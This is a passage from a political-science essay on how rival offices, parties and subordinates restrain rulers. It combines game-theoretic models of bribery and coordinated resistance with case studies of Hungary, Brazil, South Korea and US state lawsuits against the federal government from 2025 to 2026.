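This depends on the regulators being cautious. A bolder regulator could demand 60 and report the company only if it refused, and the reward of 30 would not prevent that. Laffont and Martimort acknowledge that their result holds only for "safe" offers, which the company accepts whatever else it may be hiding. Caution is plausible when a rejected offer leaves the company with evidence against the regulator, but less so when the regulator can hint at the demand.

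The saving would also vanish if the two regulators told each other what they had found, because each could then charge the full amount. Yet supervisors often need to share information to find wrongdoing. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA was slow to tell the FBI what it knew about two of the hijackers. House and Senate committees investigating the same agency must also choose whether to share what they find. Investigators who work separately are harder to buy off, but they are more likely to miss something that only makes sense when their findings are combined.

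### Conflict and consent

Regulators report to a government, but its branches answer to voters, who can punish them only crudely. Persson, Roland and Tabellini modelled this in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997) and concluded that separation protects voters only if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and both must agree on policy.

A stripped-down version shows why. Suppose a single ruler could steal 100 this year, and the voters' only remedy is to vote the ruler out afterwards. A ruler who expects to stay in office can instead take a smaller amount, r, every year. Let δ be how much the ruler values next year's income compared with this year's. Taking r for ever is then worth r/(1 − δ), so the ruler prefers restraint when

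r ≥ (1 − δ) × 100

If δ is 0.9, the voters have to put up with losing 10 a year. If they tolerate any less, the ruler does better by taking everything at once and leaving.

Dividing power makes this worse if, for example, a president and a legislature can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. Each could take whatever the other has left, so voters have to tolerate each taking about 9 a year, or 18 in total. This is a version of the "common pool" problem that Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) warned about in a companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability*.

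Requiring both bodies to agree changes the result if the president would keep the money. Legislators want to stay in office and would lose their seats for approving a theft that brought them nothing, so they refuse. Since the president can no longer take 100 alone, voters do not have to tolerate 10 a year to prevent it. Separation can also give voters information. If a president claims that an emergency requires higher taxes, legislators who would not share the proceeds have no reason to support a false claim.

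But the president may be able to offer the legislators part of the money. If they receive these side payments in full, the two bodies together face the same choice as the single ruler did, and voters again lose 10 a year. Requiring the two bodies to agree helps voters only while agreement is expensive to buy, so the conclusion depends on k in Tirole's condition.

Evidence on these predictions is indirect. In *The Size and Scope of Government*, Persson and Tabellini compared countries around 1990 and, after allowing for economic and social differences, found strong support for the prediction that presidential systems have smaller governments than parliamentary ones. But government spending is not the same as theft, and a small government may waste less or may neglect things people need. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), by Persson, Roland and Tabellini, had predicted that parliamentary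 systems would waste more but come closer to providing enough public goods.

The same model assumes that legislators in a presidential system have no reason to vote together as a bloc, which keeps the powers clearly separate. This fits the mid-twentieth-century Congress, with its independent southern committee chairs, better than today's. As Levinson and Pildes argued, a president's party now supplies much of the cohesion that the model leaves out. In a shorter article, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998) found that cohesion distributes benefits more equally than separation does, but also brings more waste and higher taxes. If so, strong parties have probably deprived American voters of some of the protection that separation gives voters in the model.

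### Checks that make officials cheaper

Voters sometimes choose to remove checks. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011; journal version 2013) offers an explanation in which voters are rational. Checks reduce what politicians can take from office, but this makes them cheaper to bribe, and a rich, well-organised elite may bribe them to block the policies that most voters want. A poor majority may therefore prefer a president who steals but is too expensive for the elite to bribe.

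The argument relies on money mattering less to people who already have a lot of it. Let r be what a president takes from office, b the bribe, v the satisfaction that money brings, and c the satisfaction a president loses by betraying supporters. The president accepts the bribe when

v(r + b) − v(r) ≥ c

Suppose satisfaction is the square root of income and c is 5. A president who takes 100 from office has a satisfaction of 10 and needs an income of 225 to reach 15, so the bribe has to be 125. If checks reduce the president's takings to 25, satisfaction falls to 5, and an income of 100 is enough to raise it to 10, so the bribe is only 75. If the majority wants to tax the elite by 110, the elite will pay 75 to stop the tax but not 125. With checks, the voters therefore save 75 in theft but lose 110 in redistribution.

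These numbers are invented, so they show only that the result is possible. Acemoglu and colleagues find that checks are less likely to emerge when the elite is better organised, and when high inequality and high potential taxes make redistribution more valuable to the majority. Their model gives no reason to expect that adding a rival with a strong motive to expose bribery would make bribes cheaper. Bribes become cheaper when officials earn less from office and bribery remains easy. Higher salaries would raise the price of a bribe without requiring any theft.

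Acemoglu and colleagues support the model with a survey of Latin American voters and with the cases of Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia. All three countries approved new constitutions by referendum, with about 72 percent in favour in Venezuela in 1999, 64 percent in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009. Venezuela's new constitution abolished the Senate, lengthened the president's term and allowed immediate re-election. Many voters believed that the old parties and legislatures served the rich, but each new constitution also offered new rights and had the support of a popular president, so the results cannot show how many people were voting against checks themselves.

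Voters may also underestimate how hard it is to restore a check once it is gone. In 2015 Venezuela's opposition won a large majority in the legislature. The supreme court, which the governing party had filled with allies, then stripped the legislature of most of its power. A majority that removes checks to control an elite depends on the president continuing to share its goals.

### When nobody has to pay

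All of these models assume that someone who could object knows about the abuse. Most members of Congress believed the executive's claims about internment in 1942 and the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, so they knew of no abuse they could be rewarded for keeping quiet about. Raising W or lowering k would have made little difference.

Loyalty is easier to include in the calculation. If a Republican chair would lose 30 in party support by exposing a Republican president, and gain 20 in publicity, W is −10 and the president does not have to offer the chair anything. This fairly describes many committee chairs under unified government. But if the only evidence for a chair's W is what the chair did, the model can explain any behaviour after the fact. A useful test would estimate W beforehand, for instance from the safety of the member's seat or plans for higher office. Elected state attorneys general have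 been found more likely than appointed ones to seek higher office, which is a start, though it does not show that lawsuits help them win.

Some officials also act against their apparent interests, as the six Republicans who voted early to impeach Nixon seemed to do. They may have judged that their voters would come to agree, or they may have thought obstruction of justice was wrong whatever the political consequences. The second motive has little place in the models, but experiments suggest it matters.

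### Dividing the people who could resist

Fear and repeated dealing are central to the political scientist Barry Weingast's model in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). A ruler faces two groups of citizens who can stop an abuse only by resisting together. The ruler takes from one group and gives part of the proceeds to the other, which then has a reason not to resist. Madison had counted on oppressive majorities finding it hard to act together, but in Weingast's model the same difficulty among citizens protects the ruler.

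*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to this situation. The ruler takes 6 from the victim, of which 3 is wasted, 2 goes to the ruler and 1 goes to the favoured group. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it succeeds. The favoured group is therefore 2 better off if it doesn't resist, because it receives 1 from the ruler and avoids the cost of 1. If the game is played only once and the favoured group is selfish, it will not resist. The victim knows this, so it doesn't resist either.

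Weingast's remedy was repetition. Suppose that after either group once fails to resist, neither ever resists again, and the ruler takes from both in every later round. The favoured group then has to weigh a gain of 2 now against a loss of 6 in each future round. With δ again as the value of the next round compared with this one, it resists when

6δ/(1 − δ) > 2

which is true whenever δ is greater than 1/4. Even fairly impatient groups could restrain a ruler in this way, provided each expects the other to resist.

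Weingast's historical case was England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked one political party, the Whigs, and the other, the Tories, let him. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties helped to replace him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed royal acts that Parliament held to be illegal, so each party could more easily predict when the other would resist. Weingast argued that written limits on power, which Madison called "parchment barriers", can be useful even if nobody enforces them directly, because people can use them to judge when to act together.

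Repetition also helps the ruler, who can remember who resisted and punish them. Cason and Mui tested this with 378 participants, mostly students, whom they paid according to performance. In each group of three, one person played the ruler and the other two could resist. In one set of eight-round games, there were nine in which only the favoured player resisted in the first round and the ruler kept taking for most of the game. In eight of those nine, the ruler made that player the next victim.

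When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted 30 percent of the time in the later rounds, up from 13 percent, and successful joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 percent. A side payment is a real expense, but a threat to punish resisters costs the ruler almost nothing if it works, because the ruler never has to carry it out. Intimidation is therefore cheaper than anything in the worked example. Members of Congress usually vote in public, so a president who wants to punish defectors knows who they are.

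Letting the two potential resisters exchange private messages helped more reliably than repetition did. Without messages, rulers who met new partners every round took from one player 92.5 percent of the time. Playing repeatedly with the same partners lowered this to between 67 and 88 percent, depending on how long the games lasted. Non-binding messages alone lowered it to 75 percent, and messages combined with fifty rounds with the same partners lowered it to below 45 percent. Joint resistance almost never happened unless the favoured player had signalled a willingness to resist. When both players had signalled this, they succeeded between 48 and 70 percent of the time.

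If everyone were selfish, such messages would have no effect in a single round, because the favoured player would always stand aside whatever the message had promised. Cason and Mui explain the results by supposing that some people dislike seeing a ruler take from others, and that a private message lets them find one another safely. The players risked small sums and could do one another no lasting harm, so the percentages are weak evidence about politics. In a later experiment, however, Cason and Mui had small groups rather than individuals make each decision and found the same rates of abuse and resistance, which makes the comparison with committees and courts somewhat more reasonable.

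Rivals inside government may need help from people outside it to act on such signals. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama modelled a ruler whose allies can defect to the opposition, while ordinary citizens can only make governing harder until some allies leave. The most effective groups in their model include both allies and citizens. A senator who shares a church or union with the people an abuse would harm has more ways to learn about it and more reason to expect support after breaking with the president.

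## 2010–2026: Rival offices in Hungary, Brazil and South Korea

In Hungary, one party could rewrite the constitution by itself, and in South Korea, a president sent soldiers to stop the legislature from voting. The United States has no recent case of either. Brazil is a federation like the United States, and its governors and judges resisted a president much more than its Congress did. Comparing the three countries helps separate the effects of rival offices, rival parties and subordinates who refuse orders.

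### Hungary: one party with two-thirds of the seats

Hungary has no states, and its single-chamber parliament chooses the prime minister. The main protection against a dominant party was that two-thirds of the members had to agree to amend the constitution or choose a constitutional judge. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, running with a small ally, won 53 percent of the party-list vote. It also won 173 of the 176 single-member districts, which lifted it to 68 percent of the seats.

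An older clause required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to write a new constitution, but two-thirds could repeal the clause, and Fidesz did so within three months. Parliament passed the new constitution in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44. Fidesz also changed the rules for the Constitutional Court so that the party could nominate judges without other parties' consent, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. When the court struck down a retroactive tax in October 2010, parliament took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen a majority of the judges. That year it added to the constitution several measures the court had rejected.

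Judges who objected had little protection. András Baka, the chief justice, criticised the government's judicial reforms, and Fidesz ended his term about three years early. The European Court of Human Rights later found that this had violated his rights, but he did not get the job back. Local governments had little protection either. Budapest elected an opposition mayor in 2019, and the next year Orbán's government took away part of cities' tax revenue.

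| Election | Winner | Party-list vote | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats it needed for a two-thirds majority in both 2014 and 2018, under an election law it had written. Two by-election defeats in 2015 cost it the majority it had won in 2014, and the two-thirds rule then constrained it because it needed a rival's votes to amend the constitution. In November 2016 it proposed an amendment to keep out asylum seekers, which failed with 131 votes. Jobbik, a far-right party that agreed with the aim, withheld its support because the government would not stop selling residence permits to rich foreigners.

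Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider who had defected in 2024. Magyar's new party, Tisza, won more than two-thirds of the seats, so it could amend the constitution without other parties' votes, as Fidesz had done. In July, parliament voted 139 to 6 to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Fidesz boycotted the session. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but its holder can check the government by sending bills to the Constitutional Court for review. Magyar argued that Sulyok had never obstructed Orbán, and Tisza's supporters feared that he would use this check against their party.

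Two weeks later, Tisza's majority put its own candidate on the Constitutional Court in what Šaravanja calls an accelerated procedure (*Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*, 2026). In August the majority elected Baka president. He warned against revenge (ABC News, *Hungary’s Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge*, 2026) and said of the Orbán years that "one party captured the state" (The Irish Times, *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president*, 2026).

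Some of the changes also limit Tisza. Prime ministers may now serve only eight years. Bayer (2026) notes in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that this rule counts Orbán's past terms but will also bind Magyar. Members of parliament may serve twelve years. Because Tisza is new, that limit removes Fidesz's veterans first, including the leader of its parliamentary group.

The next constitution is a larger test, because Tisza has the votes to adopt it without the opposition's agreement. In December the government published a bill for a forty-member drafting body that includes the opposition, universities and civic groups. The public can comment until January 15, according to *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026). *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) cites the political scientist Gábor Török, who sees self-restraint in the plan but points out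 that the body will decide nothing and the government will write the final text. *Nem szexi téma az alkotmányozás, de azzá lehet tenni* (Illik, 2026) reports that Lóránt Horváth, who leads a lawyers' group, told a press conference in October that the losers of the next election must also regard the constitution as theirs.

So separate offices did little to restrain Hungary's ruling party, because it could choose who held them and change their powers. Rival parties mattered much more, though it took sixteen years for one to win.

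### Brazil: governors and judges

Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who had praised Brazil's military dictatorship, won the presidency in October 2018 with 55 percent of the vote. His party won only 52 of the 513 seats in the lower house. He also faced 27 elected governors and a Supreme Court of eleven justices. When the pandemic began, he had not appointed any of the justices.

In March 2020 governors closed schools and shops. Bolsonaro opposed the closures and issued a decree to bring such decisions under federal control. On April 15 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that states and cities could take public health measures without federal permission. Bolsonaro then falsely told voters that the court had forbidden him to act, and he blamed governors for the lost jobs.

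The governor of São Paulo, João Doria, had campaigned alongside Bolsonaro in 2018 but wanted to run against him in 2022. His state's research institute arranged to produce a Chinese vaccine. In October 2020 the federal health minister agreed to buy 46 million doses, and Bolsonaro cancelled the purchase the next day. São Paulo gave the country's first dose in January 2021, and for several months most vaccinated Brazilians received the institute's vaccine. This is a strong example of ambition serving the public, as Madison intended. But independence also let governors make their own mistakes. In December 2020 the governor of Amazonas withdrew a closure order after street protests, and within three weeks hospitals in the state capital were running out of oxygen.

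Congress was less consistent. In August 2021 the lower house rejected Bolsonaro's plan for printed ballots, which he wanted so that he could dispute the count. The plan got 229 of the 308 votes it needed. Yet the house acted on none of the more than 140 requests to impeach him. The speaker alone decides whether such a request goes forward, so a president can avoid impeachment by satisfying one person. From 2021 the speaker was Arthur Lira, who had won the post with Bolsonaro's support. Lira also had great influence over a "secret budget", which let legislators direct money to their home districts without revealing who had asked for it. It came to about 16 billion reais (roughly $3 billion) in 2022.

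This looks like a side payment, and the secrecy made it hard for voters to object. But Lira's predecessor, an open critic of Bolsonaro, had not acted on the impeachment requests either. About a quarter of the public stayed loyal to Bolsonaro, and many legislators may have doubted that an impeachment would succeed.

Brazil's constitution gives a third of the senators the right to demand an inquiry. When they demanded one into the government's handling of the pandemic, the Senate's president stalled until a Supreme Court justice ordered him to open it. In October 2021 the committee voted 7 to 4 to recommend criminal charges against Bolsonaro, but the prosecutor general, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, did not bring them.

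Bolsonaro lost the election of October 2022 by less than two percentage points. The commanders of the army and the air force later testified that he had discussed with them a decree to overturn the result, and that they had refused. The police concluded that the navy's commander had offered his support, which he denied. On January 8, 2023, a week after the new president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. In September 2025 a panel of five justices voted 4 to 1 to convict Bolsonaro of plotting a coup, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. He denied the charges.

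### Did Brazil's court take too much power?

Critics of Brazil's Supreme Court object first to an inquiry that its president opened in March 2019 into threats against the justices and false stories about them. Prosecutors had not requested it, and he gave it to Justice Alexandre de Moraes instead of assigning it by lot. A month later Moraes ordered a magazine to withdraw an article about the court's president, but reversed the order within days. In 2022 he had the police search the homes of businessmen over messages in a private chat group, and in 2024 he blocked the social network X nationwide for more than a month.

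The trial raised similar doubts. Prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill Moraes, who nonetheless sat as one of the judges. Another judge on the panel had been Lula's lawyer, and a third had been his justice minister. Luiz Fux, the dissenter, argued that the court had no jurisdiction and voted to acquit Bolsonaro.

Defenders answer that somebody had to act when the prosecutor general would not, and the full court upheld the inquiry by 10 to 1 in 2020. This is a good argument for opening the inquiry, but not for keeping it open for years under a justice who was among its alleged victims, especially after Bolsonaro left office and a new prosecutor general took over. Brutus worried in 1788 about judges whom no one could correct. Brazil's Senate can remove a justice but never has, although Congress passed a bill in December 2025 to shorten the coup sentences.

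Separate offices, above all the court and the governors, restrained Bolsonaro for most of his term. At the end of 2022, the refusal of two commanders probably mattered more, because a court order would not have stopped the army.

### South Korea: the night of December 3, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol belonged to the conservative People Power Party, which held 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. The opposition held the other 192 and had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials. He declared martial law, saying that the opposition was paralysing the state. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members (151) demands it.

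Yoon's cabinet was supposed to deliberate first. He called in eleven ministers shortly before his broadcast, and several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Nine others got no invitation or got it too late.

| Time (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
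| 10:50 p.m. | Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, calls the declaration wrong; police start to block the Assembly's gates |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters land special forces beside the Assembly; legislators are climbing the fence to get in |
| 12:35 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the building; staff block the corridors with furniture |
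| 1:00 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts it |

Eighteen members of Yoon's party voted with the opposition. The opposition had 172 members in the chamber and did not need their votes, but the votes made it harder for Yoon to call the result a partisan manoeuvre. The party's other ninety members were absent, and many had gone to party headquarters. If Yoon's party had held the majority, the 151 members needed probably would not have reached the chamber in time.

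Time mattered because the soldiers were already in the building. The colonel who controlled military flights over Seoul testified that he repeatedly refused to let the helicopters in because nobody would tell him their purpose, which delayed them by about forty minutes. Without that delay, the troops would have landed before most legislators arrived. Kwak Jong-geun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he did not pass the order on. Another colonel told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

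Some of these officers faced prosecution, so they had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant. But the Constitutional Court, which heard several of them, also concluded that the Assembly was able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted half-heartedly. South Koreans remembered that troops had killed civilians in Gwangju in 1980 and that courts had later imprisoned the generals responsible. An officer could therefore expect to face a crowd and later a trial, and neither prospect would deter a machine built to obey.

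Some subordinates sided with Yoon. In January 2025 the presidential guards stopped investigators from arresting him, and stood aside only when the investigators returned twelve days later with a much larger force.

Removing Yoon required votes from his own party, because an impeachment motion needs 200 votes to pass. On December 7 nearly all of his party walked out, and the motion failed with only 195 members present. A week later, after large protests and a speech in which Yoon defended martial law, a second motion passed by 204 to 85, with at least twelve members of his party in favour. In April 2025 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court, including one he had appointed, voted to remove him. His opponent Lee Jae Myung won the presidential election that June.

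In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and by July he had appealed. That month the Supreme Court finalized a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing ministers, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest.

All three kinds of restraint were necessary in South Korea, at different moments. The Assembly had the legal power to end martial law, the opposition had a majority willing to use that power, and reluctant officers gave that majority time to do so.

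### What halts democratic erosion elsewhere

Three countries are too few to show how often such combinations work. Laebens and Lührmann (2021), in *What halts democratic erosion?*, looked for recent cases in which an elected government had substantially eroded democracy but the erosion stopped before democracy broke down. They found three: Benin (2007–2012), Ecuador (2008–2010) and South Korea (2008–2016). In each, parliaments or courts, civil society and the media, or electoral competition helped to stop the erosion. These pressures worked when several came at once, and when an economic downturn or a corruption scandal had already weakened the leader. Firm constraints such as presidential term limits and independent courts also helped.

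They studied only successes, so their cases cannot show whether the same pressures were present where democracy collapsed. Successes also do not always last. In 2019, Benin held a parliamentary election in which no opposition party could run.

*Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) covers failures as well as survivals. It examines 69 episodes of democratic decline between 2000 and 2023, 43 of which had not ended in breakdown, and identifies the combinations of resistance that usually went with survival. No single kind of resistance was present in every survival. The most reliable combination was peaceful protest, resistance by judges or civil servants, and either political opposition or pressure from abroad. That pattern fits 20 of the survivals, including Brazil. Resistance by judges and civil servants without the others fits only two. In another 15, including South Korea under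 an earlier president, Park Geun-hye, political opponents or defectors from the ruling party succeeded without much help from judges and civil servants.

These results support the view that offices protect democracy best when parties and citizens also defend it, but the measurements are rough. A single event in the press can count as resistance, and the study's database lists the Brazilian court's convictions of Bolsonaro's allies as a check, with no assessment of whether the court overreached. Unfinished episodes count as cases in which democracy survived. Judges and protesters are also freer to act when a government has done less to weaken democracy, so some of the resistance may be a sign that democracy was surviving rather than the cause.

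Panzano and Tomini class Hungary as a breakdown, and it fits their definition. Orbán had taken over the offices that could check him, but he still had to hold elections and count the votes. Three years after the study's data end, voters removed his government in an election with 79 percent turnout.

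## 2017–2026: States and courts against the president

When Republicans took control of the presidency and both houses of Congress in January 2025, Democrats still held more than twenty state attorney general's offices and nearly half of the governorships. Hungary's opposition had no such state offices. Democrats could use theirs to oppose President Donald Trump, who was beginning his second term, more effectively than their minorities in Congress could.

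### Two theories of state resistance

*Uncooperative Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, 2009) argues that states can be rivals of the federal government because they help carry out its policies. Legal scholars had previously described states as either rivals or helpers. Washington depends on states to run many of its programs, and the state officials who run them know the details, deal regularly with federal officials, and answer to their own voters as well as to Washington. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken call the power this gives states "the power of the servant". Some states refused to enforce parts of the Patriot Act, the 2001 surveillance law, that they thought unconstitutional. Others used federal welfare money to build programs that undermined the policy they were supposed to carry out.

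Under *Printz*, Congress may not order state officers to run a federal program. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken thought courts should allow such orders, because a state that has to run a program can also obstruct it. This seems too optimistic, since Washington can also use shared programs to put pressure on states. Federal grants to state and local governments came to nearly $1.1 trillion in 2023, about a fifth of state revenues, according to Ballotpedia's *State responses to federal mandates*. The law professors Aziz Huq and Zachary Clopton, quoted by Farnsworth and Linford in *Judicial Federalism*, describe a federal government that uses shared programs as weapons against states run by the other party.

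A state is legally safer when it withholds something it owns. In February 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey barred federal agents from using state property to prepare immigration raids. The Justice Department sued, and a judge dismissed the suit in September, according to States United Democracy Center's *States vs. Federal Overreach*.

In Bulman-Pozen's account of partisan federalism, a state usually resists a president because of party. Its power and property do not themselves give it a reason to resist. In 2010 Republican officials in 27 states sued to overturn President Barack Obama's health law, and no Democratic state official joined them. When a Republican president had earlier stopped federal funding for some stem cell research, Democrats in eight states passed laws to support it. Bulman-Pozen conceded that a reader could accept her description and still think the practice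 harmful. Gardner (2014) accepted most of it but feared that partisan federalism could undermine the protection of liberty, which he considers the main purpose of American federalism. His concern is reasonable, since a state that resists only the other party's presidents does not protect its residents from its own party's.

### Lawsuits by presidency

Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, keeps a database of lawsuits by state attorneys general. He told Grossmann, in *Can liberals stop Trump in the courts*, that the turning point was the tobacco litigation of the 1990s. Forty-six states signed a settlement worth more than $200 billion with the tobacco companies in 1998, and learned that they could change a national industry without Congress. The Supreme Court also made it easier for states to show the harm required to sue in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

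Even so, no group of states sued Obama's administration in its first year. In 2025, Democratic attorneys general filed their first suit the morning after Trump's inauguration. They had started planning in early 2024 for a second Trump term, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Versus Trump*.

| President | Suits by the other party's attorneys general | Suits by the president's own party | Other party's success rate |
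|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 55 in his second term (either party) | 13 in both terms | 64% |
| Trump, first term | 155 | 4 | 83% |
| Biden | 122 | 8 | 74% |
| Trump, second term | Nearly 100 by May 2026 (either party) | No separate count | About 78% so far |

The counts for Trump's first term and Joe Biden's term are Nolette's, as reported by Cronkite News (2025). The figure of 55 comes from Law360's *State AG Enforcement Is Poised For Another Pivot In 2025* (2025). The success rates come from Farnsworth and Linford and draw on Nolette's data. The totals depend on what counts as a multistate suit. Farnsworth and Linford counted 57 in Trump's second term at about the time Nolette had counted nearly 100.

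"Success" also includes preliminary injunctions, which block a policy only while the case continues. By November 2025, Arizona's Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, had joined 30 suits against the administration. She had won two outright and lost two. Courts had temporarily blocked the policy in 15 others, let it take effect in three, and not yet ruled in eight. Counting injunctions, Arizona had succeeded in 17 of the 22 suits with some result, or 77 percent, but it had won only two of the four that were finished.

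Attorneys general can also choose the court, because a coalition may sue in any of its members' states. Of the 34 multistate suits that Ballotpedia listed up to October 2025, the states had filed 21 in Massachusetts or Rhode Island. At the time, Democratic presidents had appointed every active judge on the appeals court above those two districts. Republican attorneys general likewise chose courts in Texas when Biden was president. The choice of court partly explains the attorneys general's high success rates.

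The most recent totals come from the Progressive State Leaders Committee, which belongs to the Democratic Attorneys General Association (Democratic Attorneys General Association, *Democratic AGs File 50th Lawsuit Challenging the Trump Administration's Lawlessness*). Lotz (2026), in *The 31 races that could shift the legal fight against Trump*, puts the committee's tally at nearly 150 cases in late October. By mid-November the committee claimed more than 150 cases and 80 wins in nearly 100 rulings. It had claimed 55 wins in 67 rulings in April, according to News From The States, and 71 in 87 in September. A partisan group has an interest in a generous count, but its win rate of just over 80 percent is close to the 78 percent that Farnsworth and Linford calculated.

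Other opponents of the administration have done worse than the states. Pagosa Daily Post's *State Attorneys General File 100th Lawsuit Against Trump Administration* cites a New York Times tracker of more than 700 suits of every kind. Courts had at least partly halted the challenged policies in over 150 of them, and the policies remained in effect in over 400. The states have good lawyers and easier access to the courts, and they may also pick stronger cases.

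Many of the states' wins concerned money. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Winning in Court on One Key Issue* quotes Maryland's attorney general complaining that states had to sue "simply to secure funding that Congress has already appropriated". In these cases, the states were defending Congress's power over spending.

### What Congress did

Levinson and Pildes had argued that a Congress run by the president's party would seldom check him, and Congress's record on spending in 2025 supports this. In July it cancelled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting at Trump's request, by 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. Under a 1974 act that Congress passed in response to Nixon, a president who proposes such a cut can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In late August Trump proposed cutting another $4.9 billion, so late in the financial year that the money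 would expire before the 45 days were up.

Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's appropriations committee, called this unlawful, but Congress did not make Trump spend the money. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had found several illegal spending freezes that year and could have sued over them but did not. Aid groups sued instead. In September the Supreme Court let Trump keep withholding about $4 billion, partly because it thought the 1974 act, which was meant to protect Congress's power over money, probably barred private groups from bringing such a case.

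The two houses differed over tariffs. In April 2025 four Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass, by 51 to 48, a resolution ending the emergency Trump had declared to justify tariffs on Canada. In the House, any member could force a vote on the same question after a fixed number of calendar days. House Republicans had blocked this in March by passing a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward that number. They extended the freeze until the end of January 2026. After it lapsed, six Republicans joined the Democrats and the House voted 219 to 211 against the tariffs. Neither house came near the two-thirds it would need to override a veto.

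Some Republican senators resisted Trump over war powers for six days. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without authorisation from Congress. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution requiring congressional approval for any further action. Five Republicans voted in favour, and Trump said that they should never win office again. The next week two of them changed sides, saying that the administration had reassured them, and Vice President JD Vance broke the resulting tie to end the Senate's consideration of the resolution. The two senators may have believed the assurances, but Trump's threat may also have influenced them, as Cason and Mui's experiments would suggest.

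Committees directed much of their investigative effort at the previous president. The House Oversight Committee, for example, investigated whether Biden's aides had hidden his decline, the kind of retrospective inquiry that MacDonald and McGrath found after a change of president. The main exception concerned Jeffrey Epstein, a financier Trump had known socially, who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Four House Republicans joined every House Democrat in a petition to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files about Epstein. Trump opposed the bill until it was certain to pass, and the House passed it by 427 to 1 in November 2025. He withdrew his support from one of the four Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, who left Congress in January 2026. The department missed the legal deadline in December but released more than three million pages the following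 month.

Republican senators defended one power of their own. During a 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, Trump demanded that they abolish the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills. They refused, presumably because they knew they would be in the minority again one day.

### The Supreme Court's rulings

Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices, and Trump appointed three of those six. In *Trump v. CASA*, in June 2025, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that a district judge generally may block a policy only for the people or states that sued, not for the whole country. The case arose from Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to immigrants. The new limit will also help Democratic presidents, since Republican states had often used nationwide injunctions against Biden. The Court left other routes open, and within two weeks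 a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order again through a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone affected.

For ordinary state lawsuits, though, the ruling means a win may protect only the states that joined. If a court found a funding condition unlawful in a case brought by California, Texas could still be subject to it. The party of a state's attorney general therefore has more influence than before on which federal policies apply to the state's residents.

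In December 2025 the Court refused, again by 6 to 3, to let Trump send National Guard troops to the Chicago area against the wishes of Illinois's governor. A federal law allows a president to take control of a state's Guard when he cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces". The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the full-time military, so a president would have to show that he could lawfully use the military to enforce the law there and that it would not be enough. The government had not shown this. Eight days later Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The decision was preliminary, and it did not limit the Insurrection Act, an older law that gives presidents wider powers to use troops.

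The tariff case was the president's most expensive defeat. Trump had relied on a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the law did not let him tax them, a power the Constitution gives to Congress, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains. Small businesses and twelve states had brought the challenges. Lower courts had ruled for them months earlier but paused their own rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so the government kept collecting the tariffs.

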